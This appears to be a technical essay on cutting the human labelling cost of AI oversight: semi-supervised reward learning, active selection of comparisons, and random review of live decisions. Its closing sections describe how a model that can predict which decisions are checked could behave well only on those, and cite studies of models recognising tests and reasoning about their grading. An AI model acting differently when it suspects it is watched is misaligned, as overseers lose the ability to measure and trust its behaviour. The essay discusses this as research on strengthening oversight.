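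They report that this approach scored nearly twice as high as the best result from a method without unlabelled data on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game in which rewards are very rare. But scores varied a lot between runs. In one comparison on this game, their method averaged 167 over three runs, with a standard deviation of 104. They also checked whether moments in another game, *Hero*, fall into groups by reward, and found the clearest group among high rewards. They used rewards predicted by their own model, so this result may partly show that the model's predictions are consistent with each other.

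### Learning what actions do

Unlabelled episodes also record how the environment responds to the agent. Every step provides a state $s_t$, an action $a_t$ and the state that followed, so a model $f$ can learn to predict the next state by minimising

$\sum_t \| s_{t+1} - f(s_t, a_t) \|^2$.

This formula contains no reward, so unjudged episodes are as useful as judged ones. The agent can then use $f$ to predict the results of its actions and a reward model to score those results. People only need to label enough outcomes to train the reward model.

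Learning $f$ doesn't require similar cases to have similar labels, so this use of unlabelled data is less risky than pseudo-labelling. Its main limit is the range of recorded experience. Without data on something similar, the model can't predict that a wet mop in an electrical socket will start a fire, and an agent that learns by trial and error may have to start a fire to get that data.

### Robot experiments from 2016 to 2022

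Finn, Yu and colleagues (2016), in *Generalizing Skills with Semi-Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, presented what they believed was the first practical algorithm for this problem with large neural networks. In their version, the agent sees rewards only in a few "labelled" environments and has to do well in a wider range of "unlabelled" ones. For a self-driving car, the labelled environments might be closed courses and the unlabelled ones city streets. The algorithm works as follows:

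1. Train a policy with ordinary reinforcement learning in the labelled environments.
2. Record its runs there as demonstrations of good behaviour.
3. Run a second policy in the unlabelled environments.
4. Adjust a learned reward so that the demonstrations score well compared with other runs.
5. Improve the second policy using the learned reward, then return to step 3.

Step 4 assumes that a run $\xi$ with total reward $R(\xi)$ occurs with probability proportional to $\exp(R(\xi))$. It looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations $D$ most probable, by maximising

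$\frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{\xi \in D} R(\xi) - \log Z$,

where $Z$ is the sum of $\exp(R(\xi))$ over all possible runs, which the algorithm estimates from a sample. Raising every run's score by 1 increases both terms by 1 and gains nothing, so the learned reward has to distinguish the demonstrations from other behaviour.

The researchers tested the method on four simulated tasks. The unlabelled environments included higher obstacles, heavier robot arms or a wider range of targets. The table gives success rates across the full range of conditions.

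| Task | Trained only in labelled environments | With unlabelled environments added | With true rewards everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering around an obstacle | 65% | 79% | 36% |
| Reaching with a two-jointed arm | 75% | 98% | 80% |
| Reaching, with the target shown in an image | 69% | 92% | 100% |
| Jumping over a wall | 56% | 79% | 86% |

The agents used 200 to 600 labelled runs per task and 300 to 1,400 unlabelled ones. In two tasks they beat agents with access to the true reward everywhere. Finn and colleagues think this happened because the learned reward was easier to learn from. Christiano and colleagues suspected something similar in their own experiments a year later.

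The researchers also tried a simpler method, which fitted a reward model to the labelled rewards and trained the policy on its predictions in the unlabelled environments. Compared with using no unlabelled experience, this raised success at jumping to 73%, but lowered it to 29% on the obstacle task and 60% on the first reaching task. More practice can make a policy worse if the reward model's predictions are wrong in the new environments.

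In all four tasks, the goal was the same in the labelled and unlabelled environments. If the unlabelled environments had also contained people to avoid, the demonstrations wouldn't have shown how to treat them.

In *Semi-supervised reward learning for offline reinforcement learning*, Konyushkova, Żołna and colleagues (2020) studied agents that learn from recorded episodes without acting. Their simulated robot arm had four tasks, such as putting an object into a box, with about 8,000 recorded episodes for each. In one version, the researchers trained the reward model on 16 to 47 successful episodes per task, with a label at every time step, and treated every step of every other episode as a failure. This is crude because some of those episodes succeeded, but the resulting policies came close to those trained on the true reward. A reward model trained on the labelled episodes alone was much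 less reliable. When the unlabelled episodes were included, using eight times as many labelled ones made little difference.

Labels that marked only which episodes succeeded, and not when, gave similarly good results with 181 to 371 successful episodes per task. Imitating those episodes reached only a third to two thirds of the score achieved with the true reward.

The count of 16 to 47 labelled episodes understates the work, because the researchers used another 59 to 101 per task to choose between candidate reward models, for a total of 95 to 117. The results also depended on the learning algorithm. One that stays close to the recorded actions tolerated errors in the learned reward, while another failed completely.

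Treating unlabelled episodes as failures is reasonable when success is rare. In oversight, the rare cases are usually the harmful ones, so the equivalent shortcut would be to assume that every unflagged case is acceptable. Any harmful case the reviewers missed would then become a training example of good behaviour.

SURF was tested on robot arms and simulated walking robots, with ten unlabelled pairs for each labelled one. On one complex manipulation task, it reached nearly 100% success with a few hundred comparisons, while the same algorithm without pseudo-labels or cropping reached about 50%. As in the other two studies, the labels came from the simulator's true reward, so none of these experiments shows how well the methods work when people make mistakes in their judgments.

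### Preference labels for language models

Researchers have recently applied pseudo-labelling to chatbot training. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) cite figures of $10 to $30 and five to ten minutes for each comparison that needs an expert. Developers often already have many single answers that people wrote for the model to imitate. Nobody has compared these answers with alternatives, so ordinary preference training can't use them.

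The method scores the winning and losing answers in the labelled pairs, then finds the threshold that best separates the two sets of scores. It treats unlabelled answers above the threshold as winners and those below as losers. Training starts with the labelled pairs and gradually gives more weight to the unlabelled answers. Lee and colleagues report that a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 1% of UltraFeedback, a large preference dataset, consistently beat strong baselines trained on 10%. If that holds more widely, the method would need only a tenth as many labelled comparisons. But the preferences in UltraFeedback come from GPT-4, so the result doesn't measure how much human labour the method would save.

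They also prove that a suitable threshold exists with high probability if the average scores of winners and losers are far enough apart. With 600 labelled pairs and normally distributed scores, a 95% guarantee that the threshold separates every winner from every loser requires a gap of about nine standard deviations. Real preferences are rarely so clear-cut. The researchers present the theorem as a conceptual foundation, and in practice they pick the threshold with the fewest estimated errors.

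Using a single threshold for all questions is also a problem, because comparisons identify only relative rewards and can't show whether a good answer to one question should outscore a good answer to another. In this method, the score is proportional to the average log-probability that the language model gives to the answer's words, so a correct but unusually worded answer could fall below the threshold and become an example of what to avoid.

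Lee and colleagues warn that a language model that labels data for its own training can reinforce its biases. Their method has some of the same risk, because its pseudo-labels depend on the model in training. *PerSPL* (2026), which trains reward models for individual users, has some safeguards. The first round of training uses only labelled comparisons, and each round starts with a new reward model. Later rounds add pseudo-labels, but only labelled comparisons determine how the system converts scores into confidence. A mistake the model makes with high confidence can still pass from one round to the next through the pseudo-labels.

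### Learning from one's own mistakes

These methods typically fail when a system trains on its own wrong answers and becomes more confident in them. A confidence threshold removes uncertain errors but lets confident ones through. If a model labels 500,000 cases with 99% accuracy, 5,000 labels are wrong, possibly more than the number of human labels. Scattered errors may do little damage, but if all 5,000 mark signed contracts as disposable, training on them teaches the model to throw signed contracts away.

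*When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied this failure in language models learning mathematics and logic. Normally, a program compares each attempt with a reference answer to set the reward. Without reference answers, a model can attempt each problem eight times and treat its most common answer as correct.

In one of their examples, the model has to use four players' results to work out how many games the last one lost. The answer is 6, because total wins must equal total losses. The model answered 3 twice, 4 twice, and 10 and 6 once each, and two attempts gave no answer. The vote went to 3. Training on that label makes the two attempts that answered 3 more likely and the only correct attempt less likely.

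Models trained this way improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The majority answers were already becoming less accurate before each collapse. When the researchers removed the problems with wrong majority answers from training, performance stayed stable, which suggests that those wrong labels were the main cause.

They then allowed true answers for 20% of the problems. The maths models trained on about 17,400 problems and were scored on six separate tests. The logic models trained on 4,500 puzzles. The table gives average test scores in per cent for three sizes of Qwen3.

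| Task and model size | Before training | Own labels only | 20% true labels chosen at random, own labels for the rest | 20% true labels with the researchers' method | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, 1.7 billion parameters | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Maths, 4 billion | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Maths, 8 billion | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Logic, 1.7 billion | 0.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
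| Logic, 4 billion | 4.5 | 26.3 | 29.6 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
| Logic, 8 billion | 12.4 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 91.0 | 92.7 |

On maths, correcting a random fifth of the labels made almost no difference. Training on that fifth alone worked better, so including the self-labelled problems hurt performance. In the logic test, training the largest model on its own labels made it worse than it was before.

A method called CARE trains small classifiers to predict which majority answers are reliable and which problems' true answers would change training most. In most runs, it kept the model's own labels for the most reliable 25% of problems, requested true answers for 20%, and discarded the other 55%. For the smallest model on logic problems, it used none of the model's own labels.

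The saving may be smaller than it looks, because the 20% budget applies across the whole of training, and the models went through the maths problems twice and the logic puzzles three times. If CARE requested answers to different problems on each pass, it could have used true answers for up to 40% of the maths problems and 60% of the puzzles. These answers also came from the datasets and were presumably almost always correct, unlike human judgements.

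### What unlabelled data can't settle

Theory does sometimes support using unlabelled data. *Semi-Supervised Off Policy Reinforcement Learning* (Sonabend-W, Laha and colleagues, 2020) presents a method for learning treatment rules from medical records. The true outcomes are often in doctors' notes that someone has to read, but imperfect clues such as diagnostic codes are available for every patient. The method predicts the missing outcomes from these clues, then uses the labelled records to correct systematic errors in the predictions. The paper proves that this method is at least as efficient as using the labelled records alone, even if the prediction model is wrong. The proof assumes that the labelled and unlabelled records come from the same population. It also concerns the accuracy of statistical estimates, so it doesn't rule out a bad decision for an unusual patient.

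Without some assumption that connects cases to labels, unlabelled data guarantees very little. Let $q$ be the standard by which people judge, $x_i$ a case and $y_j$ a label. If the standard has no influence on which cases turn up, the probability of all the data is

$\prod_{i} p(x_i) \times \prod_{j} p(y_j \mid x_j, q)$,

where the first product covers all cases and the second only the labelled ones. The standard appears only in the second product. If two standards give the same verdict on every labelled case, they fit the data equally well, and a million more unlabelled cases can't change that. The cluster assumption breaks the tie by favouring standards that treat each group alike. But that preference comes from the researcher, and the only way to test it is to label more cases.

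For the cleaning robot, "throw away loose paper" and "throw away loose paper unless someone has signed it" are two such standards if nobody has labelled a signed sheet. With a good enough camera and pretraining, the robot's software might find that signed sheets form a separate group with no labels. It still couldn't work out from the unlabelled sheets that the signed ones are worth keeping, so someone would have to look at one and say that it is.

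## Choosing which cases a human should label

If a person has time to label only 20 of the cleaning robot's 1,000 sheets of paper, it matters which 20. In *active learning*, the system or its trainer chooses the cases that people label. The usual version starts with a large pool of unlabelled cases. A program scores each case by how useful its label would be, and a person labels the highest-scoring ones. The program then retrains the model on these labels and scores the pool again.

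### Finding a cutoff

Suppose the office keeps its receipts in date order and wants the robot to throw away everything before some cutoff date. The robot isn't told the cutoff, but it can ask about individual receipts. The dates are scaled to run from 0 to 1, and the robot has to locate the cutoff to within 0.001.

If the system asks about random receipts, the nearest labelled ones on either side of the cutoff will typically be about 1/n of the date range away after n labels, so finding the cutoff to within a thousandth of the range takes on the order of 1,000 labels. Most of these labels are wasted, because once a person has said to keep a receipt from March, the answer for April is already known.

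The robot can instead ask about the receipt in the middle. The answer rules out half the line, and the next question goes to the middle of the other half. After ten questions of this binary search, the remaining stretch is 1/1,024 of the line. Reaching an error of ε takes about 1/ε random labels but only log₂(1/ε) well-chosen ones. For an error of one in a million, that means about a million random labels or about 20 well-chosen ones.

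The saving depends on correct answers. If a person gets 5% of them wrong, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is only 60%, and a single early mistake sends the search into the wrong half for good. Asking each question five times and taking the majority answer reduces the risk of failure to about 1%, but requires 50 labels. It also works only if the mistakes are independent, and someone who has misunderstood the office's policy will give the same wrong answer five times. Mistakes are also likely to be most common near the cutoff, where most of the questions in a binary search fall.

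### When no clever choice helps

Now suppose that harmful cases fill one interval of width 0.001 somewhere on the line, and everything else is acceptable. Each "acceptable" label rules out only the points close by. Finding the interval by checking points 0.001 apart takes about 500 labels on average and 1,000 at worst. Random labelling takes about 1,000 on average, so the best possible strategy saves only about half the labels.

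Once a labeled case falls inside the interval, binary search works again. It takes ten more labels per edge to locate the edges to within a thousandth of the interval's width. Mapping the whole region therefore takes about 20 labels, after the hundreds needed to find the first harmful case.

Rare bad behaviour can easily have this structure. Suppose a coding agent deletes backups only when a project uses one old version of a database. Labels on other projects are almost no help in locating the problem. Active learning is therefore good for working out the extent of a known failure, but unreliable for finding new kinds of failure.

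Finding the first case faster requires another source of information. Users may report an incident, testers may try to provoke failures, or the unlabelled data may contain a small, unusual group of cases that a person can sample.

### Rules for choosing

A reward model has to learn far more than one cutoff, and there are many possible questions to ask, since 1,000 clips of robot movement make 499,500 pairs. Most rules for selecting comparisons start from the reward model's predicted probability $p$ that a person will prefer the first output in a pair.

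The simplest rule, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the pair with $p$ closest to 0.5. It needs only one model, but it can't distinguish a model that has too little data to predict the answer from one that has plenty of data showing that people are split. Another label helps a lot in the first case and hardly at all in the second.

*Ensemble disagreement* is meant to distinguish pairs the model is unsure about because it has too little data from pairs on which people disagree. It trains several models, usually on different random samples of the same labels, and picks the pair on which their predictions $p_1, \dots, p_M$ have the highest variance. If people are split on a pair, all the models should learn to predict about 0.5, so the variance will be low.

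*Expected information gain* also takes into account how noisy the answer will be. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, use it in this form:

$\text{gain} = H(\bar{p}) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m)$,

where $\bar{p}$ is the average prediction and $H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ is the entropy, a measure of unpredictability in bits. The first term is how unpredictable the answer is overall. The second is how unpredictable it would remain if we knew which model was right. The difference is what the answer should reveal about the models. The table shows how the three rules treat four pairs when there are two models.

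| Predictions of the two models | Average | Variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 and 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| 0.05 and 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.2025 | 0.71 |
| 0.6 and 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.24 |

Uncertainty sampling treats the first three pairs as equally good, although labeling the first would give no information about which model is right. The second and fourth have the same variance, but the fourth has twice the information gain because one of its models assigns probability 1 to its answer, and a single contrary label would refute that model.

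### How much one comparison reveals

The fourth approach, *optimal experimental design*, comes from statistics. It asks how much each possible answer would narrow down the model's parameters.

Take one pair, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between the two scores. Under the Bradley–Terry model, $p = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$. Let $y$ be 1 if the person prefers the first output and 0 otherwise. The derivative of the log-probability of the answer with respect to $\Delta$ is $y - p$. The variance of this derivative is the *Fisher information*, which measures how precisely an answer pins down $\Delta$. Since $y$ is 1 with probability $p$, the variance is

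$I(\Delta) = p(1-p)$.

A comparison provides less information when its answer is easier to predict. One that splits people 50/50 carries a weight of 0.25. One that splits them 95/5 carries 0.0475, so it takes more than five of these to provide as much information as one 50/50 comparison. At 99/1, the weight is 0.0099 and it takes about 25.

Lopsided comparisons also weaken theoretical guarantees. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour, 2025) proves a bound on regret that grows with the square root of κ, the largest possible value of $1/(p(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability that the labeler prefers one option to the other. κ is 4 if every comparison is even and about 101 if the most lopsided is 99/1.

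A reward model has many parameters, so the content of a pair matters as well as its balance. Let $z$ be the difference between the two outputs' features, the numbers with which the network represents them. If the features are fixed and the score is a weighted sum of them, as in an example that Liu and colleagues discuss, fitting the reward model is a logistic regression on these differences. The information from all the labelled pairs adds up to a matrix,

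$H = \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\, z_i z_i^\top$.

The uncertainty about the score gap of any pair $z$ is then roughly proportional to $\sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$. A *D-optimal* design uses the pairs that maximize the determinant of $H$, which shrinks the overall range of plausible parameters. A *G-optimal* design minimizes the largest uncertainty of any single pair.

The matrix shows why labeling a 50/50 pair can waste time. If the two answers are nearly identical, $p$ is close to 0.5 but $z$ is close to zero, so the model learns almost nothing from the label.

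It also shows how to avoid asking the same thing repeatedly. People usually label in batches, and a rule that scores each pair separately may fill a batch with near-copies of the highest-scoring pair. Adding a pair with weight $w$ multiplies the determinant by $1 + w\,z^\top H^{-1} z$. Suppose $H$ starts as the identity matrix, $z$ has length 1 and $w$ is 0.25. The first copy of a pair multiplies the determinant by 1.25, but the second only by 1.2. Fifty copies of one pair multiply it by 13.5 in total, while fifty pairs spread evenly over ten orthogonal directions multiply it by more than 3,000.

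Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that D- and G-optimal designs solve the wrong problem, because they reduce uncertainty about the size of each score gap, whereas a reward model mainly has to identify the better output. Suppose the estimated gap for one pair is 3 ± 2. The first output is better even at the low end of that range, so another label isn't needed. For a second pair the estimate is 0.2 ± 0.5, so either output could be better. A rule based on the width of the range picks the first pair. Zhao and Jun's rule subtracts the size of the estimated gap from the margin of error, which gives −1 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second, so it picks the second.

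The difference is provably large in one artificial case with $d$ unrelated pairs, where one pair has a small true gap $\varepsilon$ and the rest have a true gap of 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a G-optimal method needs $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels to settle every pair, while the paper's method needs $d + 1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

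### Tests with robots, games and rankings

Christiano and colleagues used ensemble disagreement in their 2017 experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. They drew many pairs of recent clips and requested labels for the pairs on which the ensemble's predictions varied most. They compared this method with random selection, using synthetic labels computed from the true reward. Each robotics task used 700 labels and each game used 5,500. In some tasks, selecting by disagreement gave worse results than selecting at random. They called their measure of uncertainty a crude approximation and thought it would be better to select questions by how useful the answer was expected to be.

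Zhou and Biyik tested something close to that on 12 simulated control tasks, including walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. The labels were again synthetic, and each method could ask for only 60. They combined several selection rules with five ways of estimating a neural network's uncertainty. Information gain was the only rule that did at least as well as random selection with all five. Their own method of estimating uncertainty predicted preferences at least as well as the others. But policies trained on the different actively learned reward models performed about equally well, so better predictions didn't lead to better behaviour.

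*Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) reports the largest reduction in labeling, but its test is also the most artificial. Simulated raters compared 100 items with known true values. The best method runs in rounds, like a chess tournament, pairing the items with the highest $p(1-p)$ in each round and stopping when no informative pairs remain. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to produce a better ranking. One hundred items make only 4,950 different pairs, so random pairing must have repeated many of them several times. A simulated rater can answer independently each time, but a person would probably remember the previous answer.

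Zhao and Jun tested their rule on real human judgements from a public Anthropic dataset about helpful and harmless answers. They kept a small language model's features fixed, trained a scoring layer on top and requested labels in batches of 50. Averaged over 50 runs, the reward models trained with their rule predicted held-out human choices better than those trained with random selection or four other rules. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling started slowly and almost caught up. When the reward models chose the best of eight answers, two AI judges also favoured the answers chosen by models trained with the new rule, although some differences were within the margin of error.

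People had labelled this dataset years earlier, so the rule chose among recorded answers, and the experiment couldn't show what happens when raters face one difficult comparison after another. In the 2017 experiments, the researchers discarded any pair that people said they couldn't compare. A rule that favours close calls could produce many such pairs and waste the raters' time.

### Tests on chatbot training

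Most of the evidence for language models comes from AI judges. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), 30 open models answered each question. An ensemble predicted the quality of every answer with a margin of error, a selection rule picked two answers, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers then used the resulting comparisons to train an 8-billion-parameter chatbot with DPO and, separately, a reward model.

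Their two new rules are designed to select pairs of answers with a large gap in quality. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest gap between the highest plausible score for one answer and the lowest plausible score for the other. DRTS draws two random sets of plausible scores, then pairs the best answer under one set with the worst under the other. The table shows the gains, in percentage points, over the untrained starting models.

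| Selection rule | Answers judged per question | Chatbot, average of four tests | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random pair | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain pair | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| DRTS | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Answer of a large model over that of a small one, with no judge | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

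Chatbots trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons chosen by the new rules did better than those trained on 60,000 random ones. The rules reduced labeling much less for reward models, which needed about 40,000 comparisons to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection.

These results are compatible with the Fisher information formula, even though it gives a low weight to pairs with a large gap. The formula measures how much a label reveals about the scores, whereas DPO uses a comparison to make the chatbot more likely to write the winning answer and less likely to write the losing one. A clearly good answer paired with a clearly bad one gives a clean signal for this, even if the verdict was predictable.

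The last row of the table supports this explanation. The method in that row uses no judge and assumes that a model with 32 billion parameters always writes better answers than one with 0.6 billion. It produced the best chatbot, but its reward model did badly, and the chatbot's advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced DPO with two similar training methods. Still, the result suggests that much of the gain came from having a good and a bad example, and that the judge's labels contributed little. More than half of DRTS's advantage over random selection also came from a single test, AlpacaEval 2, which is meant to reflect human preferences.

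A month later, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, found almost no benefit from active selection. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using other reward models and GPT-5 models as judges. Their active method chose the questions on which the model's answers were least predictable, then the answer pairs with the largest predicted gap. It did about as well as random selection when a strong reward model was the judge, but worse when GPT-5-mini judged harmlessness. Qwen3-1.7B's answers beat those of its starting version 66% of the time after active selection and 85% after random selection.

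Both studies favoured large predicted gaps, so the source of the answers may explain the difference. Melikidze and colleagues chose among answers from 30 models of very different quality. Oh and colleagues chose among several answers from one model, which probably differed much less in quality. They also predicted the gap from the model they were training, while Melikidze and colleagues used a separate ensemble.

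Active selection did help Oh and colleagues' models in one way. With a weak judge, some runs trained on randomly selected cases collapsed. Gemma-2B, a small model, lost an average of 12 points on general ability tests under random selection and less than half a point under active selection. In one of the collapsed runs, the model ended up giving only empty answers, and the judge still picked them over the original ones more than 70% of the time.

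Oh and colleagues also object to the computing time, because each round took 181 seconds with active selection and 9 seconds without it. That matters if an AI judge answers almost instantly. But an expert's time is so expensive that three minutes on one processor would be worth spending to avoid even one comparison. The more serious problem is that the method didn't save any labels. That result may not apply to much larger models or other selection rules, since they tested only one rule.

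### Why the results conflict

Part of the conflict comes from different goals. Labels that help a reward model predict close calls aren't necessarily the ones that improve a chatbot, as the table above shows. Rules that favor the best answers also did badly there, because they tended to pair two strong answers.

Most active selection rules also rely on the model's estimate of its uncertainty. Ensemble members usually share a design and most of their training labels, so they can all be confidently wrong about an unfamiliar case, which leaves the rule no basis for selecting it. In Zhou and Biyik's experiments, the same rule could help with one way of estimating uncertainty and hurt with another. A good estimate should be *calibrated*, so that predictions given 80% probability are right 80% of the time. Zhou and Biyik's method had the lowest average calibration error, but they checked this on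 only one task.

Noisy answers reduce the benefit further. *ActiveDPO* (2025), a study of selection for DPO, predicts that all active methods will perform about equally on very noisy data. Disagreement between raters can have the same effect. When Zhou and Biyik used labels from a crowd of real people, none of their methods predicted the answers well. They attributed this to differences in what people wanted, which a model of a single person's preferences can't represent. If half the raters always prefer short answers and half always prefer long ones, uncertainty sampling may keep selecting questions about length without resolving the uncertainty.

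In another of Zhao and Jun's experiments, which used synthetic labels, near-duplicates made uncertainty sampling do much worse than every other method, including random selection. Of the 100 pairs they created, 60 were easy and pointed in different directions. The other 40 were close calls that all tested the same thing, with feature differences only 0.15 times as long. One answer about an easy pair gave roughly 35 to 40 times as much information along its own direction as an answer about a close call. Uncertainty sampling still used most of its labels on the close calls and left many of the easy pairs unsettled.

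Labels chosen for one model may also suit another poorly. *ActiveDPO* trained two language models on the same three selected sets of preference data, and the models' results differed markedly from set to set. A question that fills a gap in one model's knowledge may cover something the other already knows. Developers often reuse preference data for years, so a dataset that was efficient for the first model could be worse than a random one for later models.

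Active selection also makes statistical guarantees harder to obtain. Standard margins of error assume that earlier answers didn't influence which questions came next. To meet this condition, the version of Zhao and Jun's method with a full guarantee repeats all its chosen questions at the end and fits the final model only to the new answers. Repeating the questions cancels much of the reduction in labeling, and it works only if people judge each pair afresh.

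### Informative cases and dangerous cases

All these experiments measured success by averages, such as the share of preferences predicted correctly or the mean score on several tests. An average counts every mistake equally, so a rule that improves the average will direct labels to cases where mistakes are common. For safety, labels are most useful in cases where mistakes do the most harm.

Let $p(x)$ now be the probability that an action in case $x$ is unacceptable, and let $C(x)$ be the harm if it is. Uncertainty sampling in effect ranks cases by $p(x)(1-p(x))$. A simple harm-weighted rule ranks them by

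$p(x)\,C(x)$,

the expected harm if the system goes ahead. For labels that will train the system, this should also be multiplied by the number of similar cases it is likely to meet. The table compares the two rules for three things the cleaning robot might throw away, with made-up numbers.

| Item | Chance that it should be kept | Harm if thrown away wrongly | $p(1-p)$ | $pC$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
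| Handwritten note | 50% | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Sheet of printed paper | 1% | 1,000 | 0.0099 | 10 |
| Sweet wrapper | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The first rule gives the note about 25 times the priority of the printed sheet, while the second gives the sheet 20 times the priority of the note. A robot trained by the first rule would become good at sorting notes but could keep throwing away contracts.

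The harm-weighted rule can require many labels to find rare cases. If one printed sheet in 100 is a contract and nothing distinguishes contracts from other sheets, people will label about 100 sheets for every contract they find. Weighting by harm directs the search to where finding a rare case matters most, but it doesn't make those cases easier to find, and it leaves fewer labels for everyday mistakes.

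The rule also depends on $p(x)$, which comes from the system that people are trying to check. If the robot wrongly estimates a one-in-a-million chance that a printed sheet is a contract, the expected harm is 0.001, and the sheet drops to the same priority as a sweet wrapper. A safer version replaces $p(x)$ with the highest value consistent with the labels. If people have labelled 300 random printed sheets and found no contracts, contracts could still make up about 1% of them, at the usual 95% confidence level. The score therefore stays near 10, whatever the robot's estimate. For a kind of case that nobody has labelled, the highest possible value is 1, so the score is the full harm $C(x)$.

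Someone also has to estimate $C(x)$, but they can do this by category. An engineer might give a high value to every action that deletes data, spends money or sends a message outside the company, and a low value to drafts that someone will read before use. A few such decisions can cover millions of cases, but they will miss harms nobody thought of, such as a harmless-looking edit that later disables a backup.

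Comparisons don't record when both outputs are unacceptable, and choosing pairs more carefully doesn't fix this. Suppose an agent proposes two similar plans that would both destroy the company's records. Then $p$ is close to 0.5 and $z$ is close to zero, so any rule based on the size of the gap, the uncertainty or the Fisher information would either skip this pair or select it for a label that provides almost no information.

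Labels on cases chosen by any of these rules are a poor guide to how often the system fails. If people reject 10% of the cases that a harm-weighted rule selects, the rejection rate over all cases could be far lower, because the rule favors cases that seem likely to cause harm. It could also be higher, if most failures are of a kind that the rule scores as harmless.

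## Random checks of live decisions

Reviewers who want to know how often a system fails can judge a random sample of its decisions. If the sample comes from the system's real work and the verdicts also train the system, the cases people have judged can't differ systematically from the cases they haven't. Christiano built a method of supervision on this idea, *counterfactual oversight*, which he set out in the essay *Human in counterfactual loop*. It works as follows:

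1. The system meets a case and predicts how the overseer would judge each possible action.
2. It takes the action with the best predicted verdict.
3. A random number generator selects the decision for review with a small probability ε. Christiano's example is 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000.
4. If the generator selects the decision, the overseer studies the case and records a verdict, perhaps long after the event.
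5. The verdict becomes training data for the system's later predictions.

The system predicts what the overseer would say if asked (the "counterfactual") and acts on that prediction every time, including in the cases that people later review. In Christiano's original version, the random draw comes before the action, but the system can't see the result, so the effect is the same.

Anthropic's agents made about a billion decisions in August 2026. A random sample of 0.001% would have contained about 10,000 of them. Reviewing each of those for an hour would have taken about 60 people working full time for the month, whereas spending ten seconds on every decision would have taken about 17,000 people.

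Christiano gives two reasons not to lower the probability of review to zero. First, overseers who never review decisions forget how, although one person could stay in practice by reviewing a few decisions a day from a warehouse of thousands of machines. Second, the system needs data. A capable system may not need much, just as someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess that the speaker would object to dropping them. A weak system needs regular verdicts, but many similar systems can share them.

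### Why selection comes after the decision

Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* discusses two ways training only before deployment can fail. Conditions may change until the old labels no longer fit, or the training data may contain a coincidence that doesn't hold elsewhere. Suppose every contract in the cleaning robot's training office had a blue cover. The robot may learn to keep blue paper and then throw away the white contracts in the next office. If people review random decisions from the new office, white contracts appear among the reviewed cases about as often as in the robot's work.

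Let $x$ be a case, $a$ the action taken, and $Z$ equal 1 if the generator selects the decision and 0 otherwise. If $Z$ is independent of $x$ and $a$, then for any measure of harm $\ell$,

$\mathbb{E}[\ell(x,a) \mid Z=1] = \mathbb{E}[\ell(x,a) \mid Z=0]$.

A system therefore can't do well on reviewed decisions and badly on the rest, except by luck. But a small sample can easily miss rare failures.

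The guarantee no longer holds if a system can tell which decisions people will check, because it could then behave well only on those. Christiano would be surprised if researchers ever needed a cryptographic random number generator to prevent this, and he expects simpler precautions to be enough in most cases. Checks could also become predictable in more ordinary ways, for example if a review team only sampled work done on weekday mornings.

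Models can recognise tests that developers write in advance much more easily than a random draw from live work. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), models mentioned that they might be in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from two groups of such tests, but in only 0.018% of live traffic. They reasoned about how someone would grade or reward them, which is called *metagaming*, in 62% to 76% of test samples and 0.12% of live traffic. In simulated deployments, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in live traffic.

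A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) notes this about its own finding that the model Beam mentioned testing about as often in most of the developer's safety tests as in normal use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) applied simple classifiers to the internal activations of six open models. For every model, the best classifier scored a random test prompt higher than a random deployment prompt more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns readers to weigh the absence of observed failures against its findings on evaluation awareness.

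Models may inevitably recognize some tests. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) notes that many of the dangers it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that models probably don't yet do in practice, so the task itself is a clue that the model is being tested. Random reviews of live work avoid this problem because they cover only real cases, which also means they provide almost no evidence about situations that haven't come up yet.

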